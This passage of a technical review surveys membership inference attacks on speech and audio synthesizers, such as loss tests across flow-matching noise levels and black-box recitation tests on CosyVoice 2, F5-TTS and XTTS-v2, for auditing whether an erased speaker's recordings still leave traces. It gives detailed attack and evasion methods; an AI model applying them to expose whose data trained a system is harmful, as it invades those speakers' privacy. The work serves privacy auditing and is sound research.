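The same tests performed close to chance on DiffWave and FastDiff, which output a waveform instead of a spectrogram. AUCs ranged from 0.50 to 0.57 across all tests and corpora. Kong and colleagues recommend waveform models for privacy but do not establish why the results differ. The reason may be that both models normally serve as vocoders, which turn an existing spectrogram into sound. The recording's spectrogram already gives the network most of the information it needs to produce the waveform, so having trained on the clip would help it little.

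A study of music suggests that waveform output does not by itself prevent detection. *Membership Inference Attack Against Music Diffusion Models via Generative Manifold Perturbation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested DiffWave models trained on piano and mixed-genre music, and the best existing test reached an AUC of 0.62 or 0.63. On MusicLDM, which works on a compressed representation, the best reached only 0.56 to 0.58. Liu and colleagues argue that the loss is a poor signal for audio because it also depends on timbre and the complexity of the content. Their alternative measures how large a disturbance, added partway through generation, is needed to degrade the output by a fixed amount, which is slightly larger for training clips. This test raised the AUC by 0.03 or 0.04 and identified 13 to 20 percent of the training clips at a 1 percent false positive rate.

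Reconstruction-loss tests seem to work much less well on models with larger training sets. Proboszcz and colleagues tested two diffusion models that generate sound from written descriptions. On TANGO, which trained on 46,000 clips, the single-level loss had an AUC of 0.705 and identified 16 percent of the training clips at a 1 percent false positive rate. On AudioLDM2, which trained on 29,500 hours of audio, the same loss had an AUC of 0.523 and identified none. Combining clips in a statistical test gave a significant result with about 20 ten-second clips for TANGO and 300 (50 minutes of audio) for AudioLDM2.

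PIA was near chance on both models, even though it was among the best tests on Grad-TTS. This may be partly because Proboszcz and colleagues describe PIA as comparing prediction errors at two noise levels, which differs slightly from the formula Kong and colleagues published. Either way, an auditor should not assume that tests will rank the same on different synthesizers.

### Where flow matching stores the difference

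Sesmat and colleagues explain why the difference between training clips and new clips should depend on λ in flow matching. Let v* be the best possible prediction of the velocity from the mixture. Even v* has some error, because many combinations of noise and recording produce the same mixture. Call this leftover error r, so that the true velocity is v* + r. The network's error is then (v̂ − v*) − r, and squaring it and averaging over the training set gives

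training loss(λ) = E(λ) + S(λ) − 2G(λ)

where

- E is the average squared distance between the network's prediction and v*,
- S is the average squared size of r,
- G is the average inner product of v̂ − v* and r.

G is positive when the network's prediction differs from the best general prediction in the direction of the leftover error. G averages zero on new examples from the same population because the network was not trained on their leftover errors, but its average can be positive on training examples. If E and S are the same for both sets, the average loss on new examples exceeds the average loss on training examples by 2G, where G is averaged over the training examples.

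The proof that G averages zero assumes that the new examples are independent of the training set. Held-out recordings of a training speaker are not, because they contain the same voice as some training clips. If part of r comes from the voice, G could be positive for these recordings as well. A speaker-level loss test would depend on this effect, but Sesmat and colleagues did not measure it.

### The location of the peak

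The difference should be largest where the mixture gives the least help in predicting the velocity. Suppose the noise and the data are both Gaussian, with variances σ₀² and σ₁², and that the numbers in the grid are independent of one another. The covariance between the mixture and the velocity is then

c(λ) = λσ₁² − (1 − λ)σ₀²

Near λ = 0 the mixture is mostly noise, so subtracting it gives a good prediction. Near λ = 1 the mixture is mostly data and is itself a good prediction. In between, c passes through zero and the mixture carries no linear information about the velocity. Setting c to zero gives the peak:

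λ* = σ₀² / (σ₀² + σ₁²)

With a noise variance of 1 and a data variance of 0.25, the peak is at 1 / 1.25 = 0.8. For a linear model with n training examples, Sesmat and colleagues prove that G is on average about S/n, where for each number in the grid

S(λ) = σ₀² + σ₁² − c(λ)² / [(1 − λ)²σ₀² + λ²σ₁²]

| λ | Covariance c | S for each number in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | −0.375 | 0.80 |
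| 0.8 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

When the numbers in the grid are correlated or have different variances, Σ₀ and Σ₁ are the covariance matrices of the noise and the data, and the formula becomes

λ* = [tr(Σ₀²) + tr(Σ₀Σ₁)] / tr[(Σ₀ + Σ₁)²]

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For this general case the argument that the difference peaks at λ* is informal.

The theorem explains less of the measurements than it seems to. To compare different values of λ, Sesmat and colleagues plot a normalized gap:

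(error on new clips − error on training clips) / (error on new clips + error on training clips)

In the theorem's linear setting, both errors rise and fall with S, so this ratio is 1/(n − 1) at every λ and its curve would be flat. The bell-shaped curve they measured must therefore come from how neural networks behave. They suggest informally that where linear information runs out, the network has to fit more complicated patterns, and a finite training set isn't enough to distinguish general patterns from accidents of single examples. In support, they found that the network's advantage over a linear predictor was largest near the peak.

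### What averaging hides

Developers normally monitor the loss averaged over all values of λ, which dilutes a difference concentrated at the middle values. If new clips had a 10 percent higher loss at three of 11 values and the same loss at the other eight, their average loss would be less than 3 percent higher, assuming the loss is about equally large at every value.

The usual training curves can also hide the difference. As training continues, E falls and G rises, and both changes lower the training loss. The fall in E also lowers the loss on new clips, so both curves improve and the developer sees no sign of overfitting. In the main experiment by Sesmat and colleagues, the gap at the peak grew from the first epochs, long before the validation loss stopped falling. A developer who stops training when the validation loss levels off can still release a model with detectable traces.

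### The audio experiments

The main experiment used MAESTRO, a corpus of about 200 hours of classical piano. Sesmat and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter network on a compressed representation of the audio and compared its error on 5,000 training clips with its error on 5,000 new ones. The normalized gap was close to zero at both ends of the line and peaked at 0.09 between λ = 0.5 and 0.6. At the peak, the error was thus about 20 percent higher on new clips than on training clips.

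The bell shape appeared in every configuration they tried, including one with photographs of faces. Its height varied:

- It rose from 0.06 with 140 million parameters to 0.12 with 880 million.
- Choosing λ uniformly in training, instead of favouring the middle of the line, lowered it from 0.09 to 0.06.
- A different network design, which also generated worse audio, gave only 0.01.
- An extra round of training that straightens the flow, called reflow, also lowered it to 0.01.

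A weak signal can therefore reflect the design or the training schedule, even when the developer has removed nothing.

The predicted location of the peak was right for the main experiment (0.52) but less accurate when the team changed the noise. A peak at 0.52 implies that the data variance is about 0.92 times the noise variance. Quadrupling the noise variance should move the peak to about 0.81, and quartering it should move the peak to about 0.21. The published predictions are 0.59 and 0.31, which do not follow from the formula, and the measured peaks were at 0.6 to 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.4. So the peak moved in the right direction but not as far as the formula implies. The ratio of variances in the worked example above is almost the same as in the quadrupled case, so a real model might well peak below 0.8. Measuring the whole curve is safer, and Sesmat and colleagues also recommend it.

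### The attack on piano music

Sesmat and colleagues then turned the curve into a membership test. They calculated each clip's average reconstruction error at each of the 11 values of λ and gave the 11 numbers to a small neural network, which they had trained on 1,000 clips known to be in the training set and 1,000 known to be outside it. For comparison, they adapted SecMI and PIA to flow matching. MTG-Jamendo and FMA are larger and more varied music collections.

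| Test | AUC, piano | AUC, MTG-Jamendo | AUC, FMA | Piano clips identified at a 5 percent false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error at one value of λ | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 14.1% |
| SecMI, adapted | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 13.9% |
| PIA, adapted | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 36.5% |
| All 11 errors | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 56.7% |

Using all 11 errors helped on every collection. A single error depends partly on how hard the clip is to predict, and the shape of the curve probably lets the classifier allow for that. But the classifier needs labelled examples, so the auditor has to know some of the training data.

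This result is also evidence about clips rather than speakers. In MTG-Jamendo and FMA, no artist appears in both the training and test sets, so the model trained on each training clip and on other music by the same artist, but on neither for a new clip. The experiment can't separate these two effects. A test for speakers would train the classifier on held-out clips of speakers who remain in the data and clips of unseen speakers, then apply it to the erased speaker's held-out clips. No published study has done this.

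### Memorization in rectified flow

Rao and Moyer found a similar result with images. Their tests best separated training images from new ones at or near the middle of the line, λ = 0.5, where the formula puts the peak if the data and the noise have the same variance. They also improved the score in two ways that an auditor of speech synthesizers could copy.

The first improvement changes the order of averaging. The true velocity is x − ε, and the noise averages zero over many draws, so a network that had fully memorized x would predict velocities that average to x. Rao and Moyer therefore average the predictions first and calculate the error afterwards:

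T = ‖x − average of v̂ over several noise draws‖²

This raised the AUC on CIFAR-10 from 0.710 to 0.751 with five draws, but it did worse than the ordinary loss with a single draw because the noise in the velocity had not cancelled out.

They then divided T by the image's file size after JPEG compression, a rough measure of its complexity. The AUC rose to 0.849, and the share of training images identified at a 1 percent false positive rate rose from 3.1 to 27.9 percent. On TinyImageNet, a larger collection, that share rose from 5.3 to 50.0 percent.

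Such a large gain from a simple correction suggests that much of the variation in uncorrected losses comes from the images themselves. Speech recordings probably vary in the same way, but no one has tested a comparable correction for them. The size of a compressed audio file would be an obvious candidate, but it depends on background noise and pauses, so it might correct for the recording conditions better than for the voice. When Rao and Moyer trained on a compressed representation of larger photographs, they could not apply the JPEG correction, but averaging the predictions still raised the AUC at λ = 0.5 from 0.761 to 0.853.

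Training less often on the middle of the line between noise and data also reduced memorization, while image quality stayed the same or improved. Voicebox and F5-TTS could therefore differ in how detectable their training data is solely because of how often each was trained on the middle of the line, so the strength of a trace in one does not predict its strength in the other.

### Adapting the test to Voicebox and F5-TTS

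Voicebox and F5-TTS learn to fill in a hidden stretch of a recording, so their networks receive the surrounding audio as well as the noisy mixture. Leaving out a small constant, the loss that Le and colleagues give for Voicebox is

‖(x − ε) − v̂(x_λ, context, text, λ)‖²

where the context is the spectrogram with the hidden frames set to zero. The auditor should probably score only the hidden frames, since the context already contains the correct values for the others.

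To test an erased speaker, the auditor would calculate this loss on the speaker's held-out recordings at several values of λ, using the same masks and noise draws for every model. If a retrained model exists, the remaining influence at each point is

influence(λ) = loss under the retrained model − loss under the erased model

A value that was positive in the middle of the line and zero at both ends would resemble the curves that Sesmat and colleagues found. Nobody appears to have tried this on either system. Cai and colleagues have speaker-level results on F5-TTS, but they obtained them from its generated speech.

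### Text, context and the voice in the mixture

All the flow-matching experiments on audio described above used models that receive no text or context. Sesmat and colleagues point out that such inputs change the effective distribution of the data and therefore the location of the peak. For example, if the spectrogram has a variance of 1, like the noise, and the text and context together explain three-quarters of it, the unexplained variance is 0.25 and the formula moves the peak from 0.5 to 0.8. This extension of the formula to infilling is a guess, but it suggests that a test at λ = 0.5 alone could miss a trace.

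Results are mixed on whether supplying the text improves the test. In Duan and colleagues' tests of an image generator fine-tuned on varied photographs, the AUC fell from 0.875 to 0.720 when they left out the captions, and machine-written captions raised it to 0.820. Kong and colleagues found the reverse for PIA on the original Stable Diffusion, with an AUC of 0.705 with captions and 0.739 without. Supplying the transcript seems best for a synthesizer, because the network would otherwise have to predict the words as well.

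The context reveals the voice, as a voice prompt does for a codec language model. Both systems were trained partly without the context, so the auditor can omit it without giving the network an unfamiliar input. But in a reconstruction test, the mixture also contains the voice. Near λ = 1, the network can probably infer the timbre from the mixture, so prior knowledge of the speaker adds little. At λ = 0, the mixture is pure noise and gives no information about whose recording the network should predict. Any trace of the speaker left in the network should therefore help most at an intermediate λ, perhaps lower than the peak for memorized clips.

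Teacher-Guided Unlearning, which Kim and colleagues applied to Voicebox, makes a test with context harder to interpret. During unlearning, the erased speaker's context was always paired with a mixture made from speech in another voice. A loss test pairs that context with a mixture made from the speaker's real recording, a combination the unlearning did not cover. If the network relies on the context, the loss will be high even if the original training data still influences the network, but if it relies on the mixture, the loss may look normal. The loss might well be high at small λ, where the mixture reveals little, and normal at large λ. That pattern would suggest suppression but would not show whether a trace remains. The loss without context is less affected by this problem.

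### Scale and access

The signal may also be much weaker in a large synthesizer. Kim and colleagues trained Voicebox on roughly 325 times as much audio as the 154 hours of piano in MAESTRO's training set. If the gap shrank in proportion to the amount of data, as the theorem for linear models predicts, a normalized gap of 0.09 would become about 0.0003. Real networks may not follow this rule, since detection declined only modestly when Kong and colleagues increased the training data of Grad-TTS tenfold. But results on AudioLDM2 were near chance.

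All of these tests require the tester to control the mixture and the noise level that the network receives. *Noise as a Probe* (Lian, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares the requirements of different methods and notes that the tester does not need to read the weights. Anyone who has downloaded F5-TTS can run a loss test on it, but someone who uses a synthesizer through a company's website normally receives only finished audio and so cannot run one.

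## Membership tests that use only the generated speech

Someone who can't run a loss test on a synthesizer can still collect its audio. If that audio sounds very similar to a real speaker, this is poor evidence that the synthesizer was trained on the speaker's recordings, because zero-shot systems can copy almost anyone. But Cai and colleagues found that small differences in similarity can reveal whose recordings a developer used to fine-tune a synthesizer, even when the tester has no access to weights, token probabilities or noise levels. Their results are the strongest challenge to the view that testers need access to a model's internals to identify its training data.

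### Asking the model to recite a recording

The idea comes from work on images. Pang and Wang (2025), in *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Diffusion Models*, gave an image generator the caption of a suspected training picture and measured how closely the output resembled the real picture. Outsiders can use this resemblance in place of the model's training error, which they can't measure directly.

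For speech, Cai and colleagues use a query they call recitation. The tester supplies a complete recording as the voice prompt and its own transcript as the text, so the model should say the same words in the same voice. To test a speaker, the tester does this with several recordings s₁, …, sₙ and gets outputs g₁, …, gₙ. The tester then joins each set end to end and uses a speaker-verification network, E, to turn each joined clip into an embedding:

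score = cosine similarity of E(s₁ … sₙ) and E(g₁ … gₙ)

A score above a threshold suggests that the speaker was in the training data. Verification networks are unreliable on short clips, so joining the clips helps. On XTTS-v2, joining them gave an AUC of 0.841, compared with 0.772 for averaging the embeddings of separate clips. The standard test used three recordings per speaker and five recitations of each.

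Using more of a recording as the prompt can strengthen the trace of training in the output, even though the model can copy the voice directly from the prompt. Cai and colleagues tested this on single recordings by keeping the text the same and supplying either the whole recording or half of it as the prompt. The whole recording brought the output closer to the original for both training and non-training recordings, but the effect was larger for training recordings, and the average gap between the two groups grew from 0.010 to 0.019. A full prompt apparently cues details that the model stored during fine-tuning, though this experiment does not show that a held-out recording would cue them too.

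The team also tried four other queries on CosyVoice 2. Replacing half of the transcript's content words with similar-sounding ones gave a speaker-level AUC of 0.971, compared with 0.980 for recitation. For single recordings, the same change lowered the AUC from 0.896 to 0.837, and noisy or incomplete prompts lowered it to between 0.690 and 0.746.

### Testing a single recording

A voice embedding leaves out most of the differences between recordings of the same person, so the record-level test uses WavLM, a network trained on unlabelled speech to predict hidden stretches of audio. Each of its 24 layers outputs a list of numbers for every short frame of a clip.

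The generated speech rarely has the same timing as the original, so a program first matches their frames by stretching and squeezing one sequence to fit the other, a method called dynamic time warping. For each frame i of the original and each layer l, it averages the generated frames matched to i and calculates

similarity(i, l) = cosine similarity of the original frame and the averaged generated frames

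This gives a grid with one row per frame and one column per layer. A small neural network turns the grid into a membership score. The team trained that network on the outputs of a shadow model, which had the same design as the target model but was fine-tuned on different speakers.

The team had the synthesizer regenerate each recording ten times and used both the average and the variance of the results, because outputs for training recordings are usually closer to the original and vary less. On CosyVoice 2, the average alone gave an AUC of 0.869, and adding the variance raised it to 0.896. Aligning the output with the original mattered more than adding the variance. Without alignment the test was close to chance, and stretching the output uniformly to the right length gave an AUC of only 0.697.

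### Results on three fine-tuned systems

Cai and colleagues fine-tuned the public checkpoints of CosyVoice 2, F5-TTS and XTTS-v2. They used English speech from VCTK, in which 110 people each recorded about 400 sentences, and British Dialect, which has 120 speakers of six regional varieties. They chose 100 speakers at random from each corpus and assigned 50 to the model under attack and 50 to the shadow model. They divided each group of 50 into members, whose recordings they could use for fine-tuning, and non-members. Each model trained on 5,000 clips from VCTK or 3,000 from British Dialect.

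The lowest speaker-level AUC was 0.841, for XTTS-v2 on VCTK. The AUC was 0.980 for CosyVoice 2 on VCTK and close to 1 for both CosyVoice 2 and F5-TTS on British Dialect. With CosyVoice 2 on VCTK, the test detected 85.3 percent of members at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

Single recordings were harder to identify as training data, with AUCs from 0.80 to about 0.90. On CosyVoice 2 and VCTK, the record-level test found 28.1 percent of the training clips at the same false positive rate. It stayed well above chance when all the non-members were other recordings by the training speakers, so it was detecting more than whether a speaker was in the training data.

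Cai and colleagues suggest that their test detects speakers more easily than recordings because a voice stays stable from one output to the next, while the details of a recording are easily lost in the random variation of synthesis. A loss test may not share this advantage on speakers, because it scores the real recording directly and avoids that variation. When Teixeira and colleagues tested a speech recognizer by loss, recordings were easier to detect than speakers.

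The test needs little audio. With one recording per speaker, it reached an AUC of about 0.87 and detected 47 percent of members at a 1 percent false positive rate. With seven to nine recordings, the AUC approached 1 and the detection rate levelled off near 95 percent.

These figures are probably better than an auditor would get with held-out recordings. The team drew the members' test clips at random from the same pool of recordings as the training clips, so some clips were probably in both sets. If 25 of the 50 speakers were members, the training set contained about half of their VCTK recordings and four-fifths of their British Dialect recordings, and about the same shares of their test clips would have been in it. Cai and colleagues attribute the stronger results on British Dialect to its more distinctive accents, but the overlap could be part of the reason.

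With only 25 non-members, a false positive rate of 1 percent must also be calculated over repeated trials on the same people, so it does not mean that one unseen person in a hundred would trigger a false alarm.

For CosyVoice 2 on VCTK, the speaker-level test detected 88.1 percent of male members and 83.3 percent of female members at the 1 percent setting. At the record level, the AUC fell from 0.943 for clips with less than 20 percent silence to 0.748 for clips with more than 60 percent. Clips that were longer, louder or had more high-frequency sound were generally easier to detect. Some of these differences may reflect how much usable sound the test had to compare rather than how much the model had memorized.

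### How a gap of 0.04 can separate the groups

On CosyVoice 2, members scored only slightly higher than non-members. The average gap was 0.041 for men and 0.034 for women. Such a small gap can still separate the groups if scores vary little within each group. If both groups' scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and their averages differ by Δ, then

AUC = Φ( Δ / (σ√2) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With a gap of 0.04, an AUC of 0.98 implies a standard deviation of about 0.014. If the standard deviation were 0.05, the same gap would give an AUC of only 0.71.

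Suppose unseen speakers score 0.80 on average and training speakers 0.84, with a standard deviation of 0.014 in each group (invented values). A threshold of 0.83 would flag about 76 percent of the training speakers and fewer than 2 percent of the unseen ones. But if another synthesizer copies everyone slightly better, its unseen speakers might also average 0.84. A score of 0.84 is therefore evidence that a speaker was in the training data only if the auditor knows how unseen speakers score on the same system.

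The gap can be much larger for images without giving a better test. Pang and Wang tested seven publicly shared models that imitate particular artists or styles. For the van Gogh model, the average similarity was 0.92 for pictures in the style it was trained to imitate and 0.44 for unrelated pictures. That gap of 0.48 is about 12 times the gap for voices, yet the AUC was 0.91. An image model given only a caption has to supply the artist's style from what it learned, but a speech synthesizer is given a sample of every speaker's voice, which raises the scores of unseen speakers too.

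The score depends on the choice of verification network. Du and colleagues scored the same English output from CosyVoice 2 with two networks and got 0.652 from one and 0.736 from the other. On a set of LibriSpeech recordings, CosyVoice 2's output scored higher than genuine speech (0.745 against 0.697). An auditor can compare speakers only if the same network scores all of them, and even then a high score may partly reflect how the system renders speech in general.

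Recording conditions can also affect the score. In *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis*, Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025) divided each speaker's recordings into shorter and longer ones and checked whether several verification networks could tell the two groups apart. Since the speaker was the same, the error rate should have been 50 percent, the rate expected by chance. For a WavLM-based network of the kind that Cai and colleagues used, it was 32 percent, so clip length alone had changed the embeddings. With moderate white noise added, the error rate was 33 percent, and with a changed balance of high and low frequencies, it was 37 percent. Correcting that balance raised it to 49 percent.

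Recitation limits the first problem because the original and the output contain the same words. Cai and colleagues limited the others by taking members and non-members from the same corpus. An auditor who compares a narrator's studio recordings with strangers' phone recordings lacks this control, and the difference in sound quality could easily exceed 0.04.

### What the parts of CosyVoice 2 retain

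Cai and colleagues fine-tuned CosyVoice 2's language model and its flow-matching decoder separately on VCTK and repeated both tests.

| Part fine-tuned | Speaker-level AUC | Record-level AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.980 | 0.896 |
| Decoder only | nearly as high as for both | 0.685 |
| Language model only | 0.728 | 0.818 |

Most of the speaker-level signal came from the decoder, while the language model contributed more to the record-level signal. This fits the system's design, since the decoder adds the timbre of the voice and the language model controls pauses and rhythm. XTTS-v2 also fits the pattern. Its speakers were the hardest to detect, and Cai and colleagues say this is because its fine-tuning procedure does not change the part that turns its internal representation into sound.

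The decoder seems the best place to start for a loss test on an erased speaker's held-out recordings. The token loss looks more promising for the original training clips, because the language model appears to store more details of particular recordings.

However, the speaker-level result may underestimate what the language model retains about a person. Carbonneau and colleagues found that verification embeddings mainly capture pitch and timbre and largely miss speaking rate, the length of sounds and variation in pitch. The embedding could therefore miss a speaker's rhythm even if the language model had learned it and the generated speech reproduced it. *The Evolving Bottleneck in Speech Generation* (2026), a review of the CosyVoice systems, also notes that the language model still depends on the voice prompt. It makes sense to measure both losses and report them separately.

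The auditor would measure the decoder's loss using the real recording's tokens, so that the language model's errors do not affect the result. Du and colleagues trained the decoder on the absolute rather than squared error of the predicted direction, and a test should probably use the absolute error too. Removing the voice information is harder than in F5-TTS. When Du and colleagues trained the decoder without conditions, they withheld the tokens, the speaker summary and the surrounding audio together. An auditor who removes only the voice information and keeps the tokens would give the decoder an unfamiliar combination, which could raise the loss for every speaker.

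### What weakens the test

Cai and colleagues also tried to defend CosyVoice 2 against their own tests, again on VCTK. The table gives detection rates at a 1 percent false positive rate.

| Condition | Speaker-level AUC | Speakers detected | Record-level AUC | Recordings detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.980 | 85.3% | 0.896 | 28.1% |
| Training stopped early | 0.900 | 54.3% | 0.748 | 3.6% |
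| Audible noise added to the prompt (25 dB) | 0.923 | 55.9% | 0.808 | 12.6% |
| Prompt cut to its first half | 0.878 | 49.0% | 0.746 | 10.0% |
| Prompt cut to its first fifth | 0.695 | 2.4% | 0.657 | 6.5% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 10 | 0.543 | 1.5% | 0.534 | 0.6% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 4 | 0.533 | 0.8% | 0.518 | 1.0% |

Stopping training early protected individual recordings much better than it protected speakers. In a separate experiment, the speaker-level AUC had reached 0.789 after 2,500 training steps, compared with 0.692 for recordings. The model apparently learns a person's voice before it learns the details of many individual recordings.

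A company can also weaken the test by changing how it handles prompts, without removing anything from the model. Cutting every prompt to a fifth of its length lowers the speaker detection rate close to the false positive rate. This would probably make the product worse for ordinary customers too, but a negative result from an online service may still be due to how the service handles prompts.

Differentially private training brought both tests close to chance. It limits the effect of each training example by capping the size of its update to the weights and adding random noise. The parameter ε sets this limit, and a smaller value means stronger protection. The usual guarantee covers one example, not all of a speaker's clips, so it does not by itself explain the low speaker-level result. The noise may also have kept the model from learning much about any of the new voices. Cai and colleagues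 warn that this protection usually reduces speech quality somewhat.

### Large training sets and erased voices

All of these experiments detected data used in fine-tuning. If 25 VCTK speakers were members, each contributed about 12 minutes to roughly five hours of training audio. The ten people whom Kim and colleagues erased from Voicebox had each contributed about 20 minutes, but to a corpus of 50,000 hours.

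Results on audio make it doubtful that attacks on a model's original training data behave much like attacks on its fine-tuning data, as Pang and Wang expected. When Lee and colleagues tested F5-TTS before any fine-tuning, it imitated training speakers no better than unseen ones. Even the loss-based tests by Proboszcz and colleagues were close to chance on single clips for models with large training sets.

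Retraining Voicebox without the ten speakers lowered their similarity score by only about 0.015 more than other speakers' scores. A gap of that size would give an AUC of about 0.78 if scores varied as little as in the CosyVoice 2 experiment. However, scores on Voicebox may vary more, and the gap could be noise.

Cai and colleagues did not test a synthesizer after a developer had erased a speaker from it. If the erasure makes the model respond to the person's prompt in another voice, as Teacher-Guided Unlearning does, the tester can no longer usefully compare the recited speech with the original. The person's score would fall far below those of unseen speakers, and the test would classify them as a non-member even though they were in the training data.

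Lee and colleagues' steering method would probably defeat the test too, without changing the weights. It lowered the similarity score by more than four times the gap between members and non-members on CosyVoice 2. A suspiciously low score would not help the auditor either, because steering lowers the score just as much for unseen speakers.

Steering might affect the record-level test less, since Lee and colleagues designed the steering method to preserve rhythm and emotion. Memorized pauses could then survive in the altered voice. But the WavLM features also reflect the voice itself, and a classifier trained on unsteered speech might fail on steered speech. An auditor could apply the same steering to the shadow model before training the classifier, though nobody has reported trying this.

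The speaker-level test is more useful when the developer's method does not suppress the voice. After further training on everyone else, for example, Voicebox could still imitate the ten speakers. An auditor could prompt such a model to recite their recordings and compare the scores with those from a retrained model. A difference larger than those between repeated training runs would be evidence of a remaining trace.

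## Choosing the unseen speakers and judging whether a loss is unusual

Few auditors will have a model retrained without the erased speaker, so most will have to compare the speaker's loss with the losses of unseen speakers. A lower loss may be a trace of the training data, but a quieter room or longer pauses could also lower the loss, easily by more than a trace would.

### What else changes the loss

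Background noise is random, so a hissy recording has a higher loss whoever is speaking. A microphone or phone line that cuts off high frequencies leaves less to predict and probably lowers the loss. Accents that are rare in the training data and unusual names in the text should raise it. In a codec language model, longer clips should have a lower average loss, because the network predicts the later tokens after receiving more of the voice. These are expectations based on how the models work, not measurements.

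Even a small difference in the amount of silence could matter. Suppose a token of silence has a loss of 1.5 nats and a token of speech has a loss of 4.5. Someone who pauses for 10 percent of a recording then has an average loss of 4.20, and someone who pauses for 12 percent has 4.14. The invented narrator's loss was also 4.20 under models trained without her and 4.14 after her erasure, so two percentage points of extra silence would produce the same drop in loss as her trace.

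*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* reports that raw loss can be very unreliable evidence of membership. On an image classifier, guessing membership from the loss was right 60 percent of the time. But among the 1 percent of images with the lowest loss, where the guess should have been most reliable, only 48 percent were training images. The 1 percent with the highest loss were all new images. In that experiment, a high loss was better evidence that an image was new than a low loss was that it came from the training set. This doesn't apply to an erased speaker, because erasure can also raise the loss.

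### Simple data can have a lower loss than training data

The bias towards simple images that Rao and Moyer found in rectified flow is an old problem, and it can make a model predict unfamiliar data better than its own training data. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow, an image generator that computes exact likelihoods, on photographs of animals and vehicles. Its loss was 3.386 bits per dimension on the training photographs and 3.464 on new photographs of the same kind, but only 2.389 on pictures of house numbers, which it had never trained on. The loss on house numbers was therefore 1.075 lower than on the new photographs, nearly 14 times the gap of 0.078 between new and training photographs that a membership test has to detect. Two other kinds of generator behaved the same way.

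Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, trace the effect to simplicity. When they scored random noise and then blurred it in stages, the likelihood rose at each stage, and images of a single colour scored highest of all. For models trained on the animal and vehicle photographs, the correlation between an image's likelihood and its compressed size was below −0.9. They therefore subtract the compressed size, L(x), from the loss, with both in bits per dimension:

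S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

The compressor acts as a crude reference model that needs no training. This correction raised the AUC for recognizing house numbers as unfamiliar from 0.083 to 0.950. The AUC for distinguishing new animal and vehicle photographs from the training ones, which amounts to a membership test, rose only from 0.564 to 0.618. Removing the bias towards simple images did not produce a strong membership signal on this model, although Rao and Moyer gained much more from a similar correction.

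In *Problems using deep generative models for probabilistic audio source separation*, Frank and Ilse (2020) trained separate waveform generators on bass, drums, vocals and other instruments. No generator's likelihoods reliably distinguished its own kind of sound from the others. Frank and Ilse also trained generators on four artificial waveforms, and three of the four models of one design gave digital silence a high likelihood. The exception was the model of the square wave, which never takes the value zero. After further training with added noise, two of these models gave pure noise about as high a likelihood as their own waveform. The models were small and received no text or voice prompt, so the effect could be weaker in a modern synthesizer.

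The pattern also appears in brain-wave recordings, where *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports higher likelihoods for smoothed and flat signals. For diffusion models, *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) finds that complexity has a strong effect at low noise levels, so the noise level probably affects how much being quiet or muffled raises a recording's likelihood.

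### Separating the groups without consulting the model

An auditor can check for such differences with a blind baseline, a classifier that tries to separate members from non-members using the data alone. If it succeeds, a membership test could succeed for the same reason. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested blind baselines on eight published test sets for text and image models and beat the best reported attack on every one. On one set of Wikipedia passages, the best attack detected 43.2 percent of members at a false positive rate of 5 percent, while a classifier that used only word counts detected 94.7 percent. The classifier could do this because the members were older than the non-members and the words in a passage indicated its date.

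Dong and colleagues used a blind baseline to separate the official training and test portions of LibriSpeech and seven other audio datasets. They treated these portions as members and non-members when testing two audio-to-text models, Audio Flamingo 3 and Music Flamingo. Their acoustic baseline was a simple classifier that used features such as pitch, loudness and the spread of frequencies. The table gives AUCs for six of the datasets.

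| Dataset | Attack on Audio Flamingo 3 | Attack on Music Flamingo | Acoustic blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech (audiobooks) | 0.938 | 0.709 | 0.998 |
| TED-LIUM (talks) | 0.700 | 0.689 | 0.987 |
| GigaSpeech (mixed speech) | 0.876 | 0.905 | 0.789 |
| VoxPopuli (parliamentary speech) | 0.620 | 0.681 | 0.667 |
| SPGISpeech (financial speech) | 0.519 | 0.507 | 0.520 |
| Clotho (everyday sounds) | 0.524 | 0.489 | 0.482 |

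The last column makes the attack's high score on Audio Flamingo 3 with LibriSpeech less impressive. The attack's scores also correlated at 0.78 with those of the blind classifier. On SPGISpeech and Clotho, where the blind baselines were near chance, the attacks were also near chance, at 0.49 to 0.52.

However, a high score in one column doesn't always come with a high score in the other. TED-LIUM's portions can be separated almost perfectly by sound, yet the attacks reached only about 0.70, so attacks don't necessarily make full use of a difference in the recordings. On GigaSpeech the attacks beat all the blind baselines, which could be due to real memorization, or the attacks may be combining differences that each baseline captured only in part.

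Dong and colleagues also used the attack to compare training clips from one dataset with training clips from another. For Clotho and SPGISpeech, the AUC was 1.0 although every clip was a member. An auditor who takes the erased speaker's recordings from one corpus and the unseen speakers' from another could also get an AUC of 1.0 that is not evidence of membership.

The blind baseline must be adapted for a single erased speaker, because a classifier can always separate one person's clips from other people's by voice, even when the comparison is sound. The auditor can instead check where the person ranks among the unseen speakers on noise, pauses, clip length and similar features. An extreme rank on any of these is a warning that the comparison may be flawed.

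*Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) repeats the whole test on a "blind" model with entirely different training data and counts only how much more accurate the test is on the real target. For speech, the blind model would be a synthesizer that trained on neither the erased speaker nor the unseen ones. If the erased speaker has the lowest loss there too, the cause is the recordings or the voice.

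### Replacing the voice

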